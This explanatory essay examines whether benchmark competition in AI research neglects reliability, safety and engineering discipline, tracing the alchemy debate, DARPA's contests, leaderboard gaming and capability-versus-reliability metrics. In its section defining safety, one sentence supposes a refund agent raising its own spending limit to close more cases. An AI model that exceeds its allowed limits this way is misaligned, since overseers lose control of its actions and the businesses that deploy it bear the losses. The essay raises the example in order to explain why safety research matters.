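# Benchmark competition and engineering maturity in AI research: does the field neglect reliability and safety?

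## What is the complaint, and who makes it?

AI researchers compare their systems mainly on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several thousand photographs to label or a few hundred programming problems with tests that a correct program passes. A leaderboard publicly ranks systems by their scores on a benchmark. For about a decade, critics inside and outside the field have complained that this competition rewards high scores and neglects the work that makes a system dependable. Some opponents reply that new technologies nearly always work before anyone can explain them, and that AI is no exception.

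Suppose a shop uses an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as producing text, to decide refund requests. On a benchmark of past requests, the agent decides 90% correctly. That score measures capability, which is what a system can do at least some of the time. Researchers usually report capability as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the system does what it can do, including when conditions vary.

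Two shopping agents can both score 90% on a benchmark and differ greatly in reliability. The first has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any request. The second fails only when the customer paid partly with a gift card, which happens in a tenth of the benchmark's cases, and it always fails then. If each agent handles every request five times, the first gets all five right on about 59% of requests (0.9 to the fifth power), and the second does so on 90%. The shop can work around the second agent's failures by sending gift-card cases to a person. It can do much less about the first agent's failures, because it can't tell in advance which requests will go wrong. But if gift cards become twice as popular, the second agent's success rate drops to 80%, while its score on the old benchmark stays at 90%. Anyone who wants to know about reliability therefore has to measure it separately, as a group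 at Princeton has since done for AI agents.

"Safety" has two senses here. Operational safety means limits on how often and how badly a system causes harm while doing its ordinary task. An agent that sometimes overpays by five dollars is safer than one that empties the account equally often. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI through misuse, loss of control or unintended goals. It examines, for example, whether a fraud ring could steer the agent, or whether the agent would raise its own spending limit to close more cases. Definitions vary between studies, and people from different fields misunderstand each other. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2024) had to explain to a mailing list of fellow engineers that when he praised Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, for his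 work on safety, he meant "all the social implications, including military uses". He reminded them that their own field was the functional safety of engineered systems.

A field has engineering maturity when it can specify, predict and certify how its products will behave. If refund agents came from a mature field, the shop could write down the error rate it would accept, the vendor could predict the agent's error rate with that shop's customers before launch, and an outside inspector could sign off on the prediction.

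The complaint about AI combines the claims that the field does not understand its own methods, that it builds systems without an engineering discipline for doing so, and that it puts too little effort into reliability and safety. Different people make these three claims, and each claim needs different evidence. Most of the texts that defined the debate date from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT, when the systems in question labelled images, translated sentences and played board games. These texts document how the argument began but are of little use as descriptions of AI in 2026.

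### The alchemy talk

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of Berkeley won the test-of-time award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences, for an older paper on fast approximations to a family of statistical methods. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he credited alchemists with discovering metallurgy, glass-making and a number of medicines. They also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and it took a scientific revolution to clear their theories away. Rahimi worried that people were starting to use machine learning in health care and public debate, and he wanted those systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

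The technical part of the argument concerned gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in whatever direction reduces the error. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that practitioners tune a network's design until gradient descent can fit it. If someone then substitutes a better optimiser, one that reaches a low error on the training data sooner, the network can do worse on new data because people selected its design to suit the old optimiser. Software engineers call this a leaky abstraction, meaning that the components look separate but nobody can safely swap one without knowing how the others work.

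One of the talk's examples proved to be weaker evidence than Rahimi had suggested. He had described someone's training run that broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers, and presented it as a sign of how fragile the methods were. A colleague then traced the fault to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, in which the new rounding had turned a setting named β₂ from 0.999 into exactly 1. At step t Adam divides by 1 − β₂ᵗ, which is zero for every t once β₂ equals 1. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was a plain software bug, but they kept two other examples, in which changing only the order in which the computer adds numbers led gradient descent to a dramatically different solution.

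Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, and the computer before computer science. This happens, he said, because theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become practically important.

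LeCun also thought the criticism dangerous because of what had happened to neural networks. By his account, the field dropped them for more than ten years, although they worked, because there was no guarantee that training would converge on a good answer. Researchers favoured methods they could prove things about. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. Russell, a critic of the current approach, tells much the same history. In Bello's *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (2024), he recalled that one of the conference's founders proudly announced in 2005 that it had not accepted a single paper containing the word "backpropagation" (the standard way of computing the adjustments in gradient descent). Russell thinks the breakthrough of 2012 could have come 25 years sooner.

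So LeCun was probably right about the harm of insisting on proofs, but it is less clear that anyone had insisted on them. Within hours, Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that the problem was teaching, not theory, and that "math for math's sake won't help". He said that experts like LeCun had built their intuition by running more experiments than almost anyone else, while newcomers saw only whole models that mysteriously worked. He asked those experts for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let other people catch up. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, he and Recht added that by rigour they chiefly meant better empiricism: controlled experiments of the kind a physicist runs on a complicated system. They did not want to slow invention, but they regretted that empiricism had come to mean "beating benchmarks" or trying things until they worked.

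This narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. LeCun accepted the point about teaching, but in a follow-up quoted by Synced he doubted whether simple theorems about neural networks exist at all. Neither the equations of fluid flow nor the problem of three bodies moving under gravity has a general solution that anyone can write down. That is a fair reason for caution about theorems, but it does not answer the request for experiments. Aircraft designers also lack a formula for the flow over a wing, so they use wind tunnels and numerical simulation. Rahimi and several colleagues proposed similar checks for AI at a conference in Vancouver in 2018. The checks listed in Live Science's *Google AI Expert* include deleting the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and running basic sanity tests on its results.

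People outside machine learning also use the word "alchemy". In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a cryptography teacher wrote that he had long used it in class to describe his subject as it was before Claude Shannon and the inventors of public-key methods gave it a theory. This precedent is encouraging for Rahimi because cryptography did get its theory, but one subject's history is weak evidence about another's.

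The natural test of whether a field understands its methods is prediction. Researchers understand a system to the extent that they can predict what a given change to it will do, and their explanation holds up when someone else runs the controlled experiment. Success in practice does not settle the question, because the alchemists had successes too, and neither do a few broken training runs on a slide.

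### Jordan's missing discipline

Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, has a different complaint. His essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (Medium, 2018; *Harvard Data Science Review*, 2019) begins with his wife's pregnancy. An ultrasound had shown white spots around the fetus's heart. A geneticist told the couple that these were a marker for Down syndrome and that the risk was now 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, a test with a needle, would give a definite answer but carried a roughly 1 in 300 risk of killing the fetus.

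Jordan traced the numbers to researchers in Britain, who had established the link between the spots and the syndrome about a decade earlier on a lower-resolution machine. The hospital's newer machine had a few hundred more pixels per square inch, and Jordan concluded that the spots were probably noise that the older machine would never have shown. The geneticist then said that diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived. The couple declined amniocentesis and had a healthy daughter. Jordan roughly estimated that many thousands of people worldwide got the same diagnosis that day, and that some of their babies died needlessly as a result.

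The estimate is rough, and a single anecdote cannot show how common such failures are, but it illustrates very well the kind of failure Jordan has in mind. Everybody understood the statistical method, and the scanner and the British study were both fine on their own. The failure happened because nobody had the job of checking whether a risk figure from one machine still held on another. Jordan compared this to the time before civil engineering, when people put up buildings and bridges and some fell down in ways nobody had foreseen. He concluded that societies are now building large systems out of data, machines and people in the same way, and that the engineering discipline for such systems does not yet exist.

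Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, agreed in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"* (2019) that many people had neglected to separate foundational understanding from engineering. Stephen Hanson, a psychologist and brain-imaging researcher at Rutgers, disagreed with Jordan in a rebuttal titled *AI: Nope, the revolution is here and this time it is the real thing*. Hanson and Jordan debated the question in June 2021, and the transcript is in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021).

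Hanson described asking a Google team, at a poster on machine translation, how they dealt with syntax. They knew little about it and had not really worked with a linguist, but their translations were phenomenal. Jordan said he doubted that such work would succeed in the real world, and Hanson replied that it already had and that people were using it. Later events have favored Hanson's side on that point. Surprisingly, though, Hanson found the team's ignorance frightening and complained that nobody knows how these enormous networks work. Jordan said this bothered him less, because even a very simple method will pick up patterns that nobody can follow if it is given enough data. He wanted to know how to place such systems in a society where people have interests and react to one another.

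Jordan also corrected Hanson, who had summarized his position as saying that a finished science comes first and the engineering follows. In chemical engineering, Jordan answered, people built factories, learned by doing, and sometimes failed. He and LeCun therefore agree about the order of events. Jordan argues that the learning must eventually produce a discipline that covers the whole system. For example, he said that a sky full of planes that each make their own decisions would probably end in chaos, however intelligent each plane was.

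The most concise statement of the same complaint comes from medicine. In *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), then computer scientists at Johns Hopkins, wrote that machine learning "fundamentally lacks a framework for reasoning about failures". They contrasted this with reliability engineering, which is used for bridges and nuclear power plants, and which they summarized as three tasks: preventing failures, detecting and diagnosing those that still happen, and repairing the system afterwards. They defined a reliable system as one that consistently meets a written specification of the desired behaviour.

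One of their cases closely resembles Jordan's scanner. A model trained to diagnose pneumonia from one hospital's chest X-rays did well there but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. Saria and Subbaswamy observed that most remedies for this are reactive, because they require data from the new hospital before the model can be adjusted. But a developer cannot collect data from every place where somebody may later use the model, and some of those places do not exist yet. They therefore proposed that developers list the likely changes in advance and build models that are insensitive to them. They called maintenance largely an open problem, including how to tell when a model needs an update and how to update it safely. Their tutorial dealt mainly with systems that classify or predict. It cites many individual techniques for each job, but they found no framework that ties the techniques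 together.

To test this claim, one would check whether developers write specifications, whether they accurately state in advance how often a system will fail, whether anyone keeps records of failures that others can learn from, and whether an outsider can certify the result. This evidence is very different from evidence about understanding, since a laboratory might explain its neural networks very well and do none of these things.

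### Too little effort

People who say that the field neglects safety often use the bridge analogy too, but to make a different point. They point out that nobody designs a bridge first and then brings in a second team to stop it from collapsing, because staying up is part of what "bridge" means.

Russell has made this complaint for longer than most. He included a section on what would happen if AI succeeded in the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, because people in the field did not seem to be thinking about it much, as he told Quanta Magazine in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). In January 2015 he drafted an open letter calling for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" as well as powerful. Thousands of people signed it. Elon Musk provided funding, and by the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for some of it. The applications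 show that researchers would do the work if someone paid for it, but they don't establish that the field had been doing too little.

Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it takes the systems as given and treats safety as something to add afterwards. He wanted AI that is safe by construction, built from parts that engineers understand and can analyse as they analyse an aircraft. He argued that AI as a whole, and not only its safety branch, would have to become much more like aviation and nuclear power, and less like "avant-garde cookery theater". According to Russell, the companies object that no developer could make a high-confidence statement about the safety of their systems. He replied that this is a consequence of the technology they chose, and compared them to an aviation industry that had bred ever larger birds instead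 of building aeroplanes, then complained to the regulator that nobody could certify them.

But Russell asks for more than the comparison with bridges supports. He said that if the designers do their job right, "we don't have to do any testing". Aircraft makers and nuclear engineers test a great deal, using analysis and testing to check each other, and no existing branch of engineering has stopped testing. His argument is also at least as much about the field's direction as about how much it spends on safety. If he is right about the birds, a company could multiply its spending on the safety of present systems and still be unable to certify them.

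Some of the sharpest impatience comes from outside AI. In the 2024 conversation, Russell admitted that he did not know how to stop a system from misbehaving when nobody knows how it works. After hearing this, Chambers told the same mailing list of safety engineers to "watch and weep" as AI companies ignored fifty years of their profession's work on safety-critical systems (*Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, 2024). Russell was still raising concerns in February 2026, when he told a conference in Paris that the behaviour of AI systems in tests was producing "flashing warning signals" for policymakers (The Star, *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says*, 2026).

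To show that the field puts too little effort into safety, one has to know how much effort there is and how much there should be. Counts of published safety papers give a rough measure of current effort. Economists would call that effort under-investment if it were less than people would choose when they took into account everyone harmed by failures. Under-investment need not exist, because a seller who loses customers over every failure has good reason to prevent failures. Russell himself told Quanta Magazine that there is a "huge economic incentive" to get household robots right, since one or two that cooked the family cat would put buyers off the whole product. The argument for under-investment therefore has to rest on harm to people other than the customer, or on harm that customers cannot see when they buy.

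### Where the claims come apart

In Jordan's scanner example, people understood the method well but the engineering discipline was missing. Anaesthetists, by contrast, still cannot fully explain how some of their drugs produce unconsciousness, yet they use them safely every day, with dosing rules, monitors and trained staff. So even if nobody understands large neural networks, it does not follow without further argument that nobody can make them dependable. Russell's further argument is that you cannot rule out a behaviour if you have no idea what produces it. Unlike Jordan's case for engineering, his case for safety therefore relies on the claim about understanding.

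The amount of effort a field puts into reliability also does not always show how disciplined its engineering is. A field might put half its people on reliability and achieve little because each group works from its own definition and nobody pools data on failures. In a mature field, research labelled "safety" may be only a small share of the total because most of the effort goes into design codes and routine checks that every engineer applies without calling them safety work. A low share of safety papers in AI would therefore be evidence of neglect only if the field's ordinary work did not already include such checks.

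Each version of the complaint also treats benchmarks differently. Rahimi and Recht saw them as close to the centre of the problem, because a winning score had become a substitute for an explanation. Jordan was far less concerned. When Hanson dismissed the protein-folding results of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as an improvement on "just a benchmark", Jordan defended them as good science and said he would be happy if the company did more of it.

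## How did benchmarks come to organise AI research, and what do they measure?

The protein-folding result that Jordan defended came from a contest that began in 1994. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) count the 2024 Nobel Prize that John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind won for the result as the first for benchmark-driven research. AI researchers had adopted similar contests in the late 1980s, when their funders had no good way to tell whether the work was making progress.

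### Pierce's complaint and DARPA's answer

In 1969 John R. Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, wrote a scathing letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* about research on speech recognition. He said it attracted funders in the way that schemes for "turning water into gasoline" did. His more useful complaint was about method. The typical researcher, he said, built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". The letter's abstract, reproduced in an IEEE slide deck (2021), suggested that people in the field ask themselves why they were in it.

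Rahimi's request for simple experiments in 2017 was similar, except that the speech researchers of 1969 had no shared benchmark to beat.

The rest of AI had the same trouble. Koch and Peterson (2024) drew on 45 interviews, archives and publication counts for their history of the field, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They found that until the 1980s, researchers mostly demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as small puzzles and simulated worlds of blocks. The researchers assumed that a program that solved toy problems would cope with bigger ones, but it rarely did, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem. DARPA, the US defence research agency that paid for much of this work, gave a few leading laboratories two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results.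 According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when researchers presented to one another.

Funders cut back on AI research twice. After Pierce's letter and his earlier report on machine translation, they largely stopped paying for speech and language research from about 1970 to 1986, apart from one DARPA effort in the early 1970s. In the 1980s, investors put large sums into expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules written by hand. One system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the rule linking those diseases to the patient's sex. The market for expert systems collapsed late in the decade, and the unconditional grants ended with it.

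In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition in which DARPA would test every team's system on recordings that no team had heard and count the words it transcribed correctly. The winner would get the grant, but all the teams would have to share their methods. Researchers came to call this the common task framework, in which teams compete on shared data with a shared metric and a hidden test set. As Freiesleben and Zezulka note, Bill Highleyman had outlined much of the idea in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and he mailed his data to other researchers. DARPA, unlike Highleyman, had the money to make the framework the norm.

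Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, with two entries. Carnegie Mellon entered a system built on hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds tend to follow which. Linguists had derided this method as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly, then won easily the next year when five more teams joined. Counting words was a crude measure, since a trivial word counted as much as an important one, but the results settled an argument that years of debate had not. One researcher complained that the testing was like being in first grade again, but people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour.

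So the practice that Rahimi and Recht later blamed for a lack of rigour began as an attempt to impose some.

### How a hidden test set works

An organiser collects examples with known answers and divides them into two parts. Teams may do anything they like with the training part. The organiser then runs each system on the other part, the test set, and ranks the systems by their average error there. In the notation of Freiesleben and Zezulka, the measured error of a system f on n test cases is

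R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ compares the system's answer on case xᵢ with the right answer yᵢ. What people want to know is the expected error R(f), the average over all the cases that the system could ever meet from the same source.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let you infer R from R̂. The test cases must be independent of the system, so nobody may train on them; they must be drawn independently from one unchanging source; and there must be enough of them. Jordan's ultrasound example violates the second condition, because the newer machine produced a different kind of image from those in the British study.

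When the conditions hold, one test set can measure many systems accurately. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, there is at least a 95% chance that a single system's measured error rate on 10,000 test cases falls within 1.4 percentage points of its expected error rate. For k systems tested on n cases, the margin that covers all of them at confidence 1 − δ is √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n), which grows very slowly as k increases. If a thousand teams each submitted one system, the margin for 10,000 cases would still be only 2.3 points. This is a large part of why contests speed up progress. A newcomer with an odd idea can show that it works without first persuading anyone of the theory behind it, and once the winners have shared their methods, everyone else can build on them.

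That calculation assumes that nobody sees a score before choosing what to submit, but real competitors see scores all the time. Hardt (2015) explained in *The reusable holdout*, a post for Google, that changing a model in response to a test score makes the model depend on the test data. A team can then keep rising on the leaderboard without improving its model.

In an extreme case, a competitor can raise a benchmark score using only the feedback from repeated submissions. Suppose a contest has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor who never reads them submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. Each sheet scores very close to 50%. The competitor reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then takes a majority vote across all 1,000 sheets for each question. The combined sheet will score about 60%, but the same procedure would score 50% on new questions because the competitor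 has learned only a little about the original answer key.

### From ImageNet to scaling

Contests spread from speech to text retrieval and then to vision, and conferences began to run them without DARPA. According to Koch and Peterson, the main conferences gradually came to require a record score instead of a new theoretical idea to accept a paper, though a record alone was not always enough.

The most famous contest used ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs labelled with the objects they show. In 2012 a neural network named AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design was close to one that LeCun had published in 1989. The main difference was that AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters, while the older network had about 10,000. Graphics chips made it practical to train so many. Researchers concluded that larger networks and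 more data would raise scores, and this held for the next decade.

Google's transformer, a 2017 network design, made it easier to scale up language models, which could learn from unlabelled text. Since one language model can attempt almost any written task, benchmark organisers began to combine many tasks into a single score. MMLU, for example, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt observes that chief executives now cite their company's MMLU score to shareholders. DARPA had introduced benchmark scores so that a funder could check researchers' claims, and companies now use them to advertise.

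Koch and Peterson explain this history by distinguishing two ways of judging research. In *organic* evaluation, reviewers assess a paper, and other scientists then spend years citing it, using it or ignoring it. They weigh many things at once, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and how much the work explains. In *formal* evaluation, a central authority picks one or a few measures, and everyone gets a clear answer quickly. Most sciences use organic evaluation for basic research and formal evaluation for applications, such as testing a new drug in clinical trials. AI is unusual because it came to rely on formal evaluation for nearly everything, with accuracy as the single measure.

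To see what happened to other approaches, Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords belonging to five families of methods. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. The numbers for the other families stayed roughly level, so their share shrank as the field grew rapidly. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. They say it is productive, but that the field gave up explainability, simplicity and data efficiency in return for accuracy.

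The interviews suggest why individual researchers went along. A principal scientist at Apple said that adding data and computation is the easiest path because the improvement is guaranteed, while a real breakthrough is unpredictable. François Chollet, then best known for a widely used deep-learning library, said that you can always get some more improvement out of scale. He also said of his colleagues, "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering," though Jordan would presumably dispute that the work is engineering.

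Koch and Peterson's own history suggests caution in blaming benchmarks for this, because AI had 25 years of benchmark contests before 2012 in which many methods flourished side by side. They attribute this variety to weak computers, which kept any family of methods from pulling far ahead, and to reviewers, who still asked about more than benchmark scores. For example, papers commonly included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so favours methods that learn from little data. Tables that list accuracy alone later replaced most of these curves. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a revised version of the work, argues that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other, because large networks excelled at the one thing that benchmarks measured and their opacity made it harder to judge them in any other way.

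That seems plausible to me as a mechanism would to most readers of the interviews, but the counts alone cannot establish it.

The keywords identify papers on deep learning, which include work on small networks and reliability as well as scaling, and the data end in 2018. The claim that the field narrowed to scaling in particular therefore depends mainly on the interviews, and Koch and Peterson chose many of their interviewees because they were influential. Formal evaluation can also measure more than accuracy; clinical trials, for example, record side effects.

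### The case for benchmarks

In his essay, Hardt accepts nearly all the standard criticisms of benchmarks, including that people game them and that they favour big companies. But he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and points out that the critics don't explain why they worked even though researchers ignored statisticians' advice. Statisticians told researchers to lock test sets in a vault. Researchers instead put them on the internet, where anyone could download them and tune a model against them thousands of times. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things such as frogs and trucks. By the reasoning about random answer sheets, its leaderboard should have become worthless, but it helped people find designs that really were better.

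His explanation starts from the observation that the ranking of models carries over to new data to a surprising degree, even though their accuracy changes between similar datasets. Models that did well on CIFAR-10 largely did well on ImageNet, and models that did well on ImageNet did well elsewhere. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web material, making it as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

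This is a strong defence of using benchmarks to choose between methods, but it gives much less support for using them to judge how often a product will fail. The shop with the refund agent needs to know how often the agent will be wrong about the shop's own customers. That is an absolute error rate, which Hardt says does not carry over.

Hardt also doubts that this luck will continue with language models. They train on much of the internet, so nobody knows how much data relevant to a given test each one has already seen. He suggests training every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them. Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a further problem, which he compares to voting. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks, and model A leads because it beats model B on two of them. Now add two weak models that lose to both A and B on those two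 tasks but come between them on the third, where B is best. A drops to fourth place on the third task, and B takes the overall lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt works out the theory behind such problems in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025).

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, think that competitions already offer a remedy. They regard leakage and contamination, in which test material reaches a model before the test, as the most important and difficult problems in evaluating generative AI. Competition organisers have long had to deal with cheats, and have developed defences that the rest of the field could borrow. A common one is to show competitors their scores on one portion of the hidden data during the contest and to decide the winner on another. The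 competitor with the random answer sheets would then reach 60% on the first portion but fall back to 50% in the final result. A well-run competition therefore gives good grounds for believing a score, but keeping the test data secret doesn't help to establish whether the task resembles anything that users need.

### Ideas that score badly at first

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that judging work mainly by benchmark scores makes it harder to keep ideas alive until people know their worth. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it means that a trait which evolved for one purpose becomes useful for another, as when jaw bones in early mammals became part of the middle ear. Graphics chips, which engineers developed for drawing images, similarly became the hardware of deep learning. An idea can only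 find a second use if people keep it alive in the meantime, which is harder when a new approach must immediately compete on benchmarks with methods that have had years of tuning.

The historical cases that Lotfi and colleagues cite are less clear-cut than their argument. They say that the field turned away from neural networks around 2000 because a rival method, support vector machines, looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time. LeCun blames the demand for proofs that training would converge. Koch and Peterson mention both the good results of support vector machines and their attractive guarantees, and add that neural networks were hard to train. Benchmark results brought neural networks back into favour in 2012. Automatic translation followed a similar course, and Lotfi and colleagues themselves say that benchmarks eventually vindicated the neural approach. Another of their examples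 is the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which pit two networks against each other to produce realistic images. The paper did not claim that the method was better than existing ones, and a reviewer thought it might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it.

All of these ideas survived. Any idea that researchers abandoned for good because of benchmarks would be missing from the list, so it is very hard to estimate from history how much was lost. The cases are better evidence that benchmarks delay ideas than that they eliminate them.

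Lotfi and colleagues also argue that safety is harder to benchmark than a task like recognising dogs, which has right answers because a photograph either contains a dog or doesn't. Whether a system is aligned, interpretable or safe depends on criteria that people first have to agree on, and nobody has shown that higher scores track real progress there as they did for dog recognition. This is truer of some kinds of safety than of others. Whether a refund agent has emptied the account is a matter of fact, but whether it treats customers fairly depends on what people count as fair.

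### Do the scores mean what they claim?

Psychologists faced the same question with intelligence tests. They use the term construct validity for how well a test score reflects what the test is meant to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this idea to benchmarks with the formula M ∧ A → I, which means that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. A good ImageNet score supports a claim about how a model performs on new photographs from the same source if the three conditions for a test set hold. It takes further assumptions to conclude that the model is good at other collections of images, and still more to conclude that the field is getting better at recognising images in general.

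Benchmark designers often leave those assumptions unstated. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, even though the reviewers accepted weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better.

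The most damaging figure is probably that only 16.0% of the reviewed papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a benchmark of 300 questions, a model that scores 92% gets six more questions right than one that scores 90%. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the standard error of that difference is about 2.3 percentage points, so the lead could easily be luck. The review's percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper was only about halfway between chance and perfect (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

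Bean and colleagues also use AIME to show how convenient test material can mislead. Students sit this mathematics exam without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it does not predict how the model will perform on larger numbers, where language models have performed poorly.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of 56 benchmarks directly by running 53 models on them. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models similarly, and benchmarks for different things should agree less. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. Among capability benchmarks, those for "reasoning" often agreed as strongly with those for "knowledge" as with each other. In some cases, agreement depended more on the format of the questions than on their subject.

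When companies release a commercial model, the only bias result they report is often its accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. A company could therefore raise its bias score by improving the model's general reasoning. Safety benchmarks also agree only weakly with each other. Some may be bad measures, or "safety" may cover several separate properties, which would fit Lotfi and colleagues' point that the criteria are unsettled. Desai and colleagues used only tasks with a single exchange, so their study doesn't show how well benchmarks for agents would do.

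A leaderboard can mislead even when the test behind it is sound, because companies choose which results to publish. Lotfi and colleagues cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) for the finding that undisclosed private testing benefits a handful of providers. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each measured score by about 10 points either way (one standard deviation). The best of the ten scores will on average be about 15 points above the true value, whereas the score of a company that tests and publishes only one version will on average match its true value.

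### One model, two scores

The software around a model also affects its score. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for it from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a system must discover by acting in them. The gap came from the harness, the software that passes a model's moves to the test and controls what the model can remember between steps.

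According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model using the Standard harness carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less to achieve, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had been complaining about this for some time. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game when run with OpenAI's own harness. No leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. The complaint is reasonable, because if customers will use the model with its memory intact, a test without it understates the performance they will get.

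But the two harnesses measure different things, and people soon confused their results. At the launch, OpenAI presented 99.9% as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW admitted that its own coverage had done the same. On the same harness, the comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still about an eightfold improvement. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, an AI with general human-level ability.

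The Standard figure is better for comparing models, and the other figure is more useful to someone who plans to run Astra on OpenAI's software. Both figures are averages over many levels, with each level weighted by how efficiently the model acted compared with a human baseline, so neither shows whether the model would do as well on a second attempt. A shop that builds a refund agent on Astra will also connect it to its own records and set its own limits on what the agent may remember and do, which creates a new harness that has no score until the shop tests it.

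## Do more capable systems become more reliable?

Suppose agent A always solves the same 60% of a benchmark's tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task on any attempt. Like the two refund agents described earlier, they have the same average score.

Researchers can distinguish capability from reliability by having an agent attempt each task several times. If the agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k attempts succeed, called pass^k, is p^k. Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Researchers average each of these measures over a benchmark's tasks.

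| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Which agent is better depends on the use. A programmer who can test whether a program is correct can run agent B until one passes, and will almost always have a solution within five attempts. The shop that handles refunds has no such test and pays out on the first attempt, so it would prefer agent A. The shop could also run agent B five times and take the majority answer, but this would raise its success rate only from 60% to 68%, even if the runs failed independently. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

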